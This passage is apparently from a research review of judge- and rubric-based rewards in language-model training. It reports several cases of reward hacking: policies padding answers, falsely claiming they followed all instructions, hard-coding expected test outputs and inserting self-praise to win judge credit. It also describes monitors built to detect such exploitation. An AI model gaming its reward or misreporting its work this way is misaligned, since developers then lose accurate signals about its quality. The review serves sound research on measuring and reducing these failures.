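The researchers started with people's written comments on about 40,000 pairs of answers. A language model turned each comment into short principles, such as "accuracy of information", and recorded whether the answer satisfied them. The researchers discarded the 13.8% of judgments marked "partially", because the comments gave no reliable way to convert "partially" into a number. They kept only principles that several reviewers had raised independently, which left about 33,000.

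They then trained a judge to predict yes or no for a given answer and principle, and compared it with a conventional preference model trained on the same prompts and answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench measure how often a judge picks the better of two answers.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no judge trained only on "helpfulness" | 79.9% | 71.4% |
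| Yes/no judge trained on specific principles | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Switching to yes/no labels improved the scores by 1.4 and 2.5 points, and naming specific principles added another 3.7 and 4.9. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from stating what the judge should look for.

Despite the method's name, the policy's reward is continuous rather than binary. It is the same difference between the judge's Yes and No log-probabilities that Fan and colleagues use, so a confident yes gets a higher reward than a hesitant one. Training Qwen3-32B this way raised its score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard v2 from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when the preference model supplied the reward. But the judge wrote out its reasoning before deciding and the preference model didn't, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the yes/no labels.

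Keeping the judge's confidence seems useful. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, a Mistral-7B judge put 75.3% of groups in perfect order with graded scores that kept its confidence, but only 31.4% with binary verdicts. A stronger Qwen judge reduced the gap, to 84.9% against 62.8%, and identified the best answer almost as often with binary verdicts (95.0%) as with graded ones (96.2%). Much of the remaining loss is probably due to ties, since a few yes/no verdicts can produce only a few different totals.

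### Rewriting search queries

The Vanguard study reports that graded rewards clearly outperformed binary ones. Bansal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions to help a search system find better passages. Their binary reward checked whether a passage containing the answer appeared near the top of the results. Their graded retrieval reward gave more credit when passages containing the answer ranked higher and when there were more of them, and it reduced the score if the rewrite dropped important words or was badly formed.

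The full reward added a rubric with four criteria: keeping the question's intent, naming the right entities, being specific, and being well formed. A judge model scored each criterion from 0 to 2. To design the rubric, experts had graded about 100 rewrites and explained their marks.

Recall@3 is the share of questions for which one of the first three passages contains the answer. The middle column shows how many groups of eight rewrites had different rewards before training.

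| Method | Groups with a signal | Recall@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Rewriting by prompting alone | – | 67.9% |
| Binary reward | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Reward with a few levels of recall | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Graded retrieval reward | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded retrieval reward and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The paper reports a gain of up to 6%, which is the six-point difference between the last row and the binary reward. The binary run barely improved on prompting alone, and both did worse than leaving the original question unchanged. The full method scored 2.1 points higher than the original question.

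The graded retrieval reward gave more groups a signal, but the rewriter trained with it scored 71.94%, almost the same as the 71.91% for the original questions. The reward favours keeping the question's wording, so the model may have learned to change very little. Only the runs with the rubric beat the original questions, by similar amounts at all three rubric weights tried, from 15% to 45%.

The rubric also made the result less dependent on how many passages the reward covered. When Bansal and colleagues trained on the first ten passages and tested on the first three, recall was 69.0% with the retrieval reward alone and about 73.6% with the rubric. Two judges not used in training also gave slightly higher marks to answers based on the rubric-trained model's searches, but they didn't assess the binary run.

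The comparison with the binary reward has a serious flaw, because only the graded runs replaced groups that gave no training signal with new ones. Bansal and colleagues deliberately left replacement off in the binary run to show the shortage of signal. Each training step used eight questions, so at the initial rate of 6.5%, the binary run had about one useful group every two steps, while replacement could fill all eight places in the graded runs. Mistral's training software replaces groups without signal under a binary reward too. Doing the same here would have required many more rollouts, but it would have shown whether the binary reward was uninformative or just needed the extra sampling.

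The study also provides only weak evidence about the tasks the method is meant for. Bansal and colleagues present the method for fields such as finance, where no program can check the result. But they trained and tested on Natural Questions, a public collection of general questions with known answers, and used a general rubric instead of a financial one. In both training and testing, a program searched the retrieved passages for the known answers, and this check made up 55% to 85% of the full reward. Without known answers, a developer would have only the rubric, and none of the runs used the rubric alone.

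## How often judges are wrong, and what their errors do to training

When a task has no known answer, the reward depends on a judge model's verdicts. To find out how often the verdicts are right, researchers have experts check the same answers against the same criteria. Experts also disagree with one another, so the natural benchmark for a judge's agreement with experts is how often two experts agree.

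### Agreement with experts

*FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, compares judge models with financial analysts one criterion at a time. Three analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three judge models checked 4,052 criterion-report pairs. On average, a judge and an analyst agreed on 84.8% of the pairs, while two analysts agreed on 81.1%.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two graders who each answer yes 90% of the time would agree on 82% of items by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

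κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa averaged 0.69 between judges and analysts and 0.62 between analysts, so the judges still came out slightly ahead.

Judges can agree with analysts more often than analysts agree with each other if the judges make fewer mistakes. Suppose every item has one correct yes/no verdict and all mistakes are independent. Two analysts who are each right with probability h agree with probability h² + (1 − h)², so 81.1% agreement implies that h is about 0.89. A judge that is right with probability j agrees with such an analyst with probability jh + (1 − j)(1 − h), so 84.8% agreement implies that j is about 0.94. The judges would then be wrong about 6% of the time. Their error rate would be higher if judges and analysts tend to make the same mistakes, since shared mistakes also count as agreement.

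Experts sometimes agree more closely than this. *DRBench Pro* (2026), which tests research reports in professional fields, had ten PhD-level annotators label criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Two of the ten labelled each of 3,695 pairs of a report and a criterion, and their kappa was 0.84. A judge's kappa of 0.69 would be higher than the experts' on the financial benchmark but much lower than the experts' on this one.

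How well judges agree with people also depends on the type of criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judge models with three people on questions about culture. On a verifiable rubric, agreement between judges and people was 88% of the agreement among the people themselves, but on two subjective rubrics it was only 58% and 66%. The paper also describes how comparing a judge with the average of three people's scores, while comparing the people only with one another, can make the judge appear to beat human agreement when it doesn't. This happens because an average is steadier than any one person's score.

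Judges are also less accurate on difficult cases than their overall averages suggest. On the harder part of *RubricEval* (2026), a set of 3,486 instruction-following test items, GPT-4o was right only 56% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model now, but Gunjal and colleagues used its smaller version as their training judge. Judges in *RubricEval* were more accurate when they checked one criterion at a time instead of a whole list, and when they reasoned before deciding.

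*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) cites HealthBench, which covers medical answers, as part of the evidence that the best models can agree with people as often as people agree with each other on some tasks. For the paper, two experts in rubric data also reviewed 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on HealthBench criteria, and neither found a mistake. But a judge that is wrong 6% of the time would make no mistakes in 50 verdicts about one time in twenty. On a set of 454 criteria, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all agreed on 81.5%. On the rest, at least one of the three must have been wrong, assuming that a correct verdict exists.

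### Random and systematic errors

If a judge gets 8% of its verdicts wrong, the error in a single yes/no score has a standard deviation of √(0.08 × 0.92), or about 0.27. Averaging ten criteria with independent errors reduces this by a factor of √10, to about 0.09.

Errors with a shared cause, such as a judge's preference for confident answers, don't average out in this way. When the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over k criteria is

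τ² × (1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ)

where τ² is the variance of a single error. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.20 for ten criteria, and it never falls below 0.19 however long the rubric is.

Adding more judges may help less than expected for the same reason. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* argues that agreement among judge models doesn't show that they agree with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) concludes that decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, make mistakes on the same cases as language models.

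In training, it also matters whether the policy can make the errors more likely. Let a be the chance that the judge passes a bad answer and b the chance that it fails a good one. If both are fixed, a good answer earns 1 − b on average and a bad one earns a, so the gap between them is

1 − a − b

If a judge passes 8% of bad answers and fails 8% of good ones, the gap in average pass/fail reward between good and bad answers shrinks from 1 to 0.84, but good answers still earn more. On average, training pushes the model in the same direction as it would without errors, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

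Random errors still add noise to training. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a perfect pass/fail judge would give them all 0, and the group would provide no training signal. A judge that randomly passes 8% of wrong answers will pass at least one of the eight 49% of the time. If it passes exactly one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. These mistakes reinforce different things in different groups, so they mostly cancel over many groups.

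Now suppose the judge passes any answer that contains the phrase "clinical studies show", and 8% of the untrained model's answers are bad ones containing it. The error rate is again 8%, but now the policy can get more reward by using the phrase more often, which raises the error rate.

Systematic errors don't always push the model in the wrong direction. If the judge wrongly passes the same criterion for every answer to a prompt, all the answers gain the same credit and GRPO subtracts it, so the model learns nothing from that criterion. A simple count of correct verdicts treats this error as equally bad as one the model can exploit by using a particular phrase.

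### Training on wrong verdicts

An earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), tested random errors directly. They trained a model on programming problems and deliberately corrupted the pass/fail results at chosen rates. The table gives the highest average unit-test score that each run reached:

| Correct programs failed | 5% of wrong programs passed | 30% passed | 50% passed |
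|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

With 30% of verdicts wrong in each direction, the best score was only about two points lower than with 5%. The large drop came when both rates reached 50%, where the gap 1 − a − b is zero and the verdict is a coin toss. Even that run reached 0.781, so the scores left little room to show the harm from less noise. Taking each run's peak also favours noisy runs, and nearly all the results come from single runs that used the same random seed.

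A model can't learn to trigger random errors, so this experiment covers only the least harmful kind. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* used real judges, whose errors depend on what the answer contains. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models on HealthBench and chose 12 as training judges. They used these judges to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and also trained the largest on *PRBench* (2025), a set of legal and financial tasks with expert-written criteria.

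Each HealthBench run lasted about 100 steps, with 120 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then marked the trained models' answers to held-out prompts. These three reference judges also provided the verdicts for measuring the accuracy of the training judges. The table shows some of the results on HealthBench's hard tasks, where 1 is full marks:

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judges | 8-billion policy | 1.7-billion policy |
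|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Training with a judge that disagreed with the reference judges on 35% of criteria still raised the larger policy's score from 0.16 to 0.29. The two Gemma models, which are free to download, did at least as well as the much more expensive Grok 4.20. On this evidence, a developer doesn't need the most accurate judge available.

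But accuracy may still matter. LFM2 24B was right about as often as a coin toss, and the smallest policy trained on its verdicts collapsed, with its average answer shrinking from 808 tokens to about one by step 49. Qwen3 8B was almost as accurate as Grok 4.20, yet policies of all three sizes scored lower after training on its verdicts than before. Plesner and colleagues couldn't explain this. Qwen3 8B had failed to return any verdict on 8.2% of criteria in screening, which may be part of the reason.

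Results are also less favourable on a test that mixes hard and ordinary tasks. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.29 before training. Training raised that score with only three of the 11 judges that had completed runs, and lowered it with seven. The 8-billion-parameter model gained more, rising from 0.33 to as much as 0.46.

When the researchers left out the runs with Qwen3 8B as the judge, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores that they could attribute to the choice of judge. Consistency, meaning how often a judge repeated its own verdict when asked again, accounted for less than 1%. This result fits the distinction between random and systematic errors, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent. However, the analysis is only descriptive, and for the 8-billion-parameter policy alone, with Qwen3 8B included as a judge, no measure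 accounted for more than about 10%.

At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, marking the 96,000 answers in a HealthBench run would cost about $12,800 with Opus 4.6 and $43 with Gemma 4 26B. Gemma 4 26B finished, on average, one point out of 100 behind the best judge in each test of the largest policy. But the researchers picked it after seeing the results. They also didn't train a policy with Opus 4.6 or the other reference judges, so they don't know how much better an expensive judge would have been.

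### Errors that a policy can learn

Plesner and colleagues didn't test whether the policies in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* exploited their judges. The reference judges might have had some of the same weaknesses as the training judges, in which case exploitation would have looked like improvement. On *PRBench*, the average answer grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit, whichever judge was used. By the end of training, between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off at the limit. The extra length could be useful detail or padding that the judges rewarded.

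The runs were also short, at 100 steps, which may not be enough for a policy to learn to exploit a judge's errors. Razin and colleagues found that gains from less accurate rewards could reverse with longer training, so weak judges could still do serious harm in longer runs even if short runs are robust to them.

Yu and colleagues show why an ordinary accuracy test can miss such weak points. Their judge works through a rubric for questions about images, and a program checks whatever criteria it can. They trained the judge on verdicts decided by a vote among several frontier models. The share of criteria it judged correctly rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, but "correctly" here meant in agreement with other models, not with experts.

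They then tested the trained judge on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, with 250 of each of four kinds. They repeated the test with each of three safeguards removed. The last four columns show how often bad answers wrongly earned credit:

| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
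| All safeguards | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Judge sees the target values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program to check values | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

On ordinary answers, all four settings look equally good, and the one without a program is nominally the best. On answers written to fool the judge, the error rate is 18–22%, several times the rate on ordinary answers. A judge that can see the image or the target value may supply the correct answer when the policy hasn't given one. The safeguards reduce these errors by a few percentage points, and most remain.

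The right-hand columns are a better guide to the risk than the 95%, because training moves a policy towards whatever earns credit. This also reconciles the training results. A policy can tolerate many random errors because it can't exploit them, but even a rare error can become important if the policy learns to cause it.

Yu and colleagues' full method did work in training. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model that reads images, for 1,000 steps on each of three datasets. For comparison, they trained it on the same data with a check of the final answer alone. The figures are averages over 15 benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 73.5:

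| Training data | Final answer only | Rubric with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are between 0.8 and 1.7 points. Yu and colleagues saved each run every 100 steps and reported the version with the best average on these same benchmarks, which inflates both columns. The rubric runs also differed from the others in several ways, including the partial credit and the gate on essential criteria, so the comparison can't show how much the more reliable judging contributed.

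### Judges that preferred the machine's version

A judge can also have a bias that affects almost every comparison. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from each of a set of well-written computer science papers. They had a model write a replacement of about the same length, then asked a judge which version was better. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge, and every judge saw the two versions in both orders. The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing.

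Using a rubric made this worse: when GPT-5.6 designed the instructions for writing each section's rubric, the machine-written section scored higher than the human-written one every time. The initial rubrics mostly listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. The models' sections often read like summaries of the whole paper, so they met more of these criteria, while the human-written sections lost marks for material their authors had deliberately left out. The weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* similarly rewarded coverage in medical answers.

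These percentages are error rates only if the published section was the better one, as the Meta team assumed. This is reasonable for papers chosen for their quality, but the human tests in the report didn't compare the originals with the machine's versions.

To correct the bias, Li and colleagues at Meta used the published sections to improve the rubrics. One model writes a rubric for each section from a general set of instructions, and a judge scores the human and machine versions against it. Another model receives the gap between the scores and the cases where the machine version won, then revises the instructions so that the rubrics favour the human version. The instructions have a length limit, so the model can't keep adding requirements.

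The first trial used only 52 sections from 13 papers and seven rounds of revision. On the held-out papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human-written sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for machine-written ones. The revised rubrics rewarded choosing what to include and staying within the section's purpose.

This procedure could produce rubrics that only detect whether a human wrote the text. The team told the model to avoid superficial clues, and another test suggests that the rubrics measure quality to some extent. Human sections from well-written papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's, while those from poorly written papers scored only 0.37 points higher.

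They then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, using the new rubrics and a much larger Qwen model as the judge. After the first round of training, the policy scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, on a scale where the human originals score 10. On a second set of rubrics, aimed at its remaining faults, its score fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0. Another round that included the second set brought that score back to 10.4. The final model's lowest score on any of three sets was 9.6, compared with 8.1 before training.

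The same method raised story-writing scores from 2.8 to 8.2 but Wikipedia-article scores only from 2.7 to 4.0. The choice of judge mattered even with better rubrics. When Qwen3.5-27B itself applied the learned rubrics to stories and Wikipedia articles, it again scored another model's writing above the human originals.

The story rubric also didn't capture a change in sentence length, which a simple program could measure. The model's sentences grew from an average of 13 words before training to 27 after, compared with 17 in the human stories. Adding a reward based on comparing such features with the human text brought the average down to 20 without lowering the rubric score.

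Meta first presented the method in September 2026, and Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) counted only 38 human judgments in the evidence for it. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model to its untrained version by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. Splits this uneven are very unlikely to be luck, and they are evidence that training improved the writing, although the researchers were judging a method they had developed. The rubric scores also suggest that the trained model came close to the experts' originals, but the researchers compared it only with its untrained version, so their preferences don't support that conclusion.

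## How trained models exploit judges and rubrics, and what reduces it

A policy can raise its reward without improving if it learns to write answers that the judge wrongly credits, or if it meets the criteria as written while getting worse at things the rubric doesn't mention. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects separately at Scale AI.

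### Answers that the judge wrongly credits

The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. To choose the training judges, they had several models check the untrained policy's answers and compared each model's verdicts with the majority vote of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

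| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly rejected, medicine | Wrongly rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
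| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used for training, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. The three frontier models were not used in training, but served as a reference panel that checked the policy's answers to 300 test prompts every 25 steps.

The main measure is the exploitation rate. At each check, the researchers find the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit 25 steps earlier. The rate is

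(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

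Some of this is ordinary judge error rather than exploitation, because an unreliable judge will newly credit some criteria by mistake even if the policy learns nothing. Before training, the panel gave the medical answers about a quarter of the available reward. If those answers met about a quarter of the criteria, the error rates in the table imply that 37% of the weak judge's credits and 18% of the strong judge's were already wrong. The strong judge's 15–21% in medicine therefore looks like ordinary error. The weak judge's rate also started near its ordinary error rate, but the rise to 65% suggests that the policy was learning to cause the judge's mistakes. The science rates are higher than the same calculation predicts, so ordinary error explains less of them.

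Training with the weak judge still helped at first, raising the medical policy's HealthBench score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but the score fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Plesner and colleagues found cheap judges adequate in HealthBench runs, but those runs lasted only about 100 steps, so they would have ended before a decline like the one under the weak judge. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

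The panel is clearly more reliable than GPT-4o-mini, but it may be no more reliable than GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because the rates count only credits that all three panel members rejected, but that claim assumes the members rarely make the same mistake.

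The researchers also had a model explain each of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and sorted the explanations into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, such as a reason that a reader could infer.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or a general mention of the topic, in place of the specific claim.

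The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. This suggests that the wording of the criteria contributes to the mistakes. For example, splitting a compound criterion into separate requirements should prevent some mistakes of the first kind, whichever judge a developer uses.

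### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Even a perfect judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged the answers both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. (The paper's table of majority votes, which excludes ties, implies 86.3% and 82.2%.)

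The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A likely explanation is that the rubrics rewarded inclusion much more than avoidance. The researchers had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a safety warning or a style feature. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

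Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The policy seems to have learned to include more of everything, much as the weighted sum encouraged in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. When an answer to a prompt met more inclusion criteria, it also tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these correlations don't prove that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline.

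The size of the decline also depends on the rubric-free judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This rule is sensible for medicine, but it penalizes a model that has learned to list more items. All the judges were models, and each training condition had only one run.

On HealthBench prompts, the disagreement was smaller. Excluding ties, a majority of the judges preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 57% when they didn't. The overall rating without the rubric fell by only 0.24. HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding faults (22.5%), but that can't explain the smaller fall, because the judges were rating the same trained policy. Training a second policy on more balanced rubrics would test the explanation.

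A stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the final overall rating from one of the panel models fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

### How quickly a policy finds a bias

With an ordinary judge, researchers can't easily tell when exploitation begins, because they don't know all the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. (They are a different group from the one behind *RLBFF*.) Their reward is

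clean score + 0.5 × b

An ordinary judge with a rubric gives the clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The researchers tried four features: certain words, expressions of good wishes, praise of the answer itself, and a particular layout.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the clean score levelled off or fell while the total reward kept rising. The policy didn't learn to use good wishes in the instruction task or the special layout in the medical task, perhaps because those features rarely appear there.

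| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins | Benchmark score | Score without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions, layout | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Medicine, good wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Medicine, certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
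| Medicine, self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. Exploitation began sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because training on the clean score already reinforces features that good answers tend to have. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so the policy took much longer to exploit it.

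Self-praise also did the most damage on both tasks, so a short trial can miss the worst exploit. Four of the six exploits began after step 100. The two that began earlier left the model slightly above its untrained HealthBench score of 42.8, so someone checking only that score would have seen an improvement.

How fast an exploit spreads also depends on how easily the model can produce it. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words, good wishes and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the layout only 66%. Once exploitation began, the layout spread far more slowly than the other features. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected this.

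The experiment used one small model and one bias at a time. The bonus was also large relative to the clean score of 0.5 that an answer had to exceed to count as successful. A real judge's biases may be weaker and harder to separate, so the step numbers are unlikely to carry over to other training runs.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs and estimates when exploitation began, without seeing the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down when the change began. The best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 training steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed the exploit in three of the runs. All six runs contained an exploit, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

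### Whether pass/fail rewards are safer

Partial credit gives a policy more ways to get reward without finishing the task, such as the 0.2 for code that merely ran. A pass/fail reward removes these partial rewards, but its criteria for a pass can still be wrong.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared several flawed rewards on a task where a program can calculate the true score exactly. In the task, a set of rules allows or blocks an action by a piece of software, based on ten features such as the tool involved and the user's role. The model must state the decision and name the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, a program can work out which features caused each decision.

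The true score is mainly the F1 of the named features, so it rewards naming the relevant ones and penalises naming others. If three features matter and the model names those three plus five others, its recall is 1 but its precision is only 0.375, so its F1 is 0.55.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each reward and tested it on 96 new cases. Two figures in a cell are from two runs.

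| Training reward | True score afterwards | Steps without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.731 | – |
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Pass/fail on the decision alone | 0.714 | 137 |
| Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 | 75 |
| Exact score, with 15% random errors per feature | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
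| Exact score, using rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Judge model identifies the named features | 0.865 | 26 |

The policy exploited the two rewards that ignore precision by naming more features than it needed. These rewards resemble a rubric that gives credit for including things but never for leaving anything out. The exact score also gives partial credit, but padding lowers it, and the model improved under it, so partial credit was not the problem in itself.

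The pass/fail reward failed differently. It checked only the decision, which the model almost always got right, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. The quality of the explanations drifted slightly downward. This isn't a clean comparison of pass/fail and partial credit, because a pass/fail reward that required exactly the right features would have been much harder to satisfy.

The random-error result looks worse than the results of the earlier experiments with noisy verdicts, but the noise was also heavier. With a 15% error rate on each of ten features, about 80% of answers have at least one feature misjudged. The judge model did no measurable harm, but it was tested in only one run.

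The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In ten repeats with different software and settings, the reward that checked only whether the named features were enough always produced a lower true score than exact training. But the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller. In one repeat, the pass/fail reward lowered the true score by about as much as the reward that checked only whether the features were enough (0.094 versus 0.093).

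Models have also exploited pass/fail rewards. He and colleagues used a reward that required every instruction to be met, but early in their experiments the model learned to add statements that it had followed all the instructions, which misled the judge. Models that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues rewarded for passing visible tests wrote the expected answers into their programs. A pass/fail reward based on the same tests would have given those programs full reward. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit which found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept an incorrect repair. Models could exploit those tasks, though the audit doesn't show that they do.

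A program's checks can also be accurate but incomplete. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares ordinary RLVR on checkable instructions with an alternative, CALIF. Across five model configurations, CALIF's answers won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and lost 222, so the ordinary reward apparently left much of the answers' quality unmeasured.

A pass/fail reward protects against tricks that exploit a single criterion mainly while the policy is weak. Suppose a rubric has seven criteria, and the policy learns a trick that makes the judge always accept one of them, which it previously met half the time. If the reward is the fraction of criteria met, the trick adds 0.5/7, or about 0.07, on average. If the reward requires all seven, the trick helps only when the answer also meets the other six. If the policy has a 50% chance of meeting each of those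 independently, the trick adds less than 0.01 on average. If it has a 90% chance, the trick adds about 0.27, almost four times as much as under partial credit.

### Changing the rubric

The simplest remedy is to add criteria for known exploits. He et al. added two to every rubric. One required the answer to be free of oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other required it to be complete. Without them, the policy tended to produce misleading statements or overlong answers. The researchers report that the criteria solved the problem in their experiments, but they judged this by reading answers and give no rates of exploitation. They also trained their judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its F1 against human labels from 0.515 to 0.728. They found the trained judge harder to exploit.

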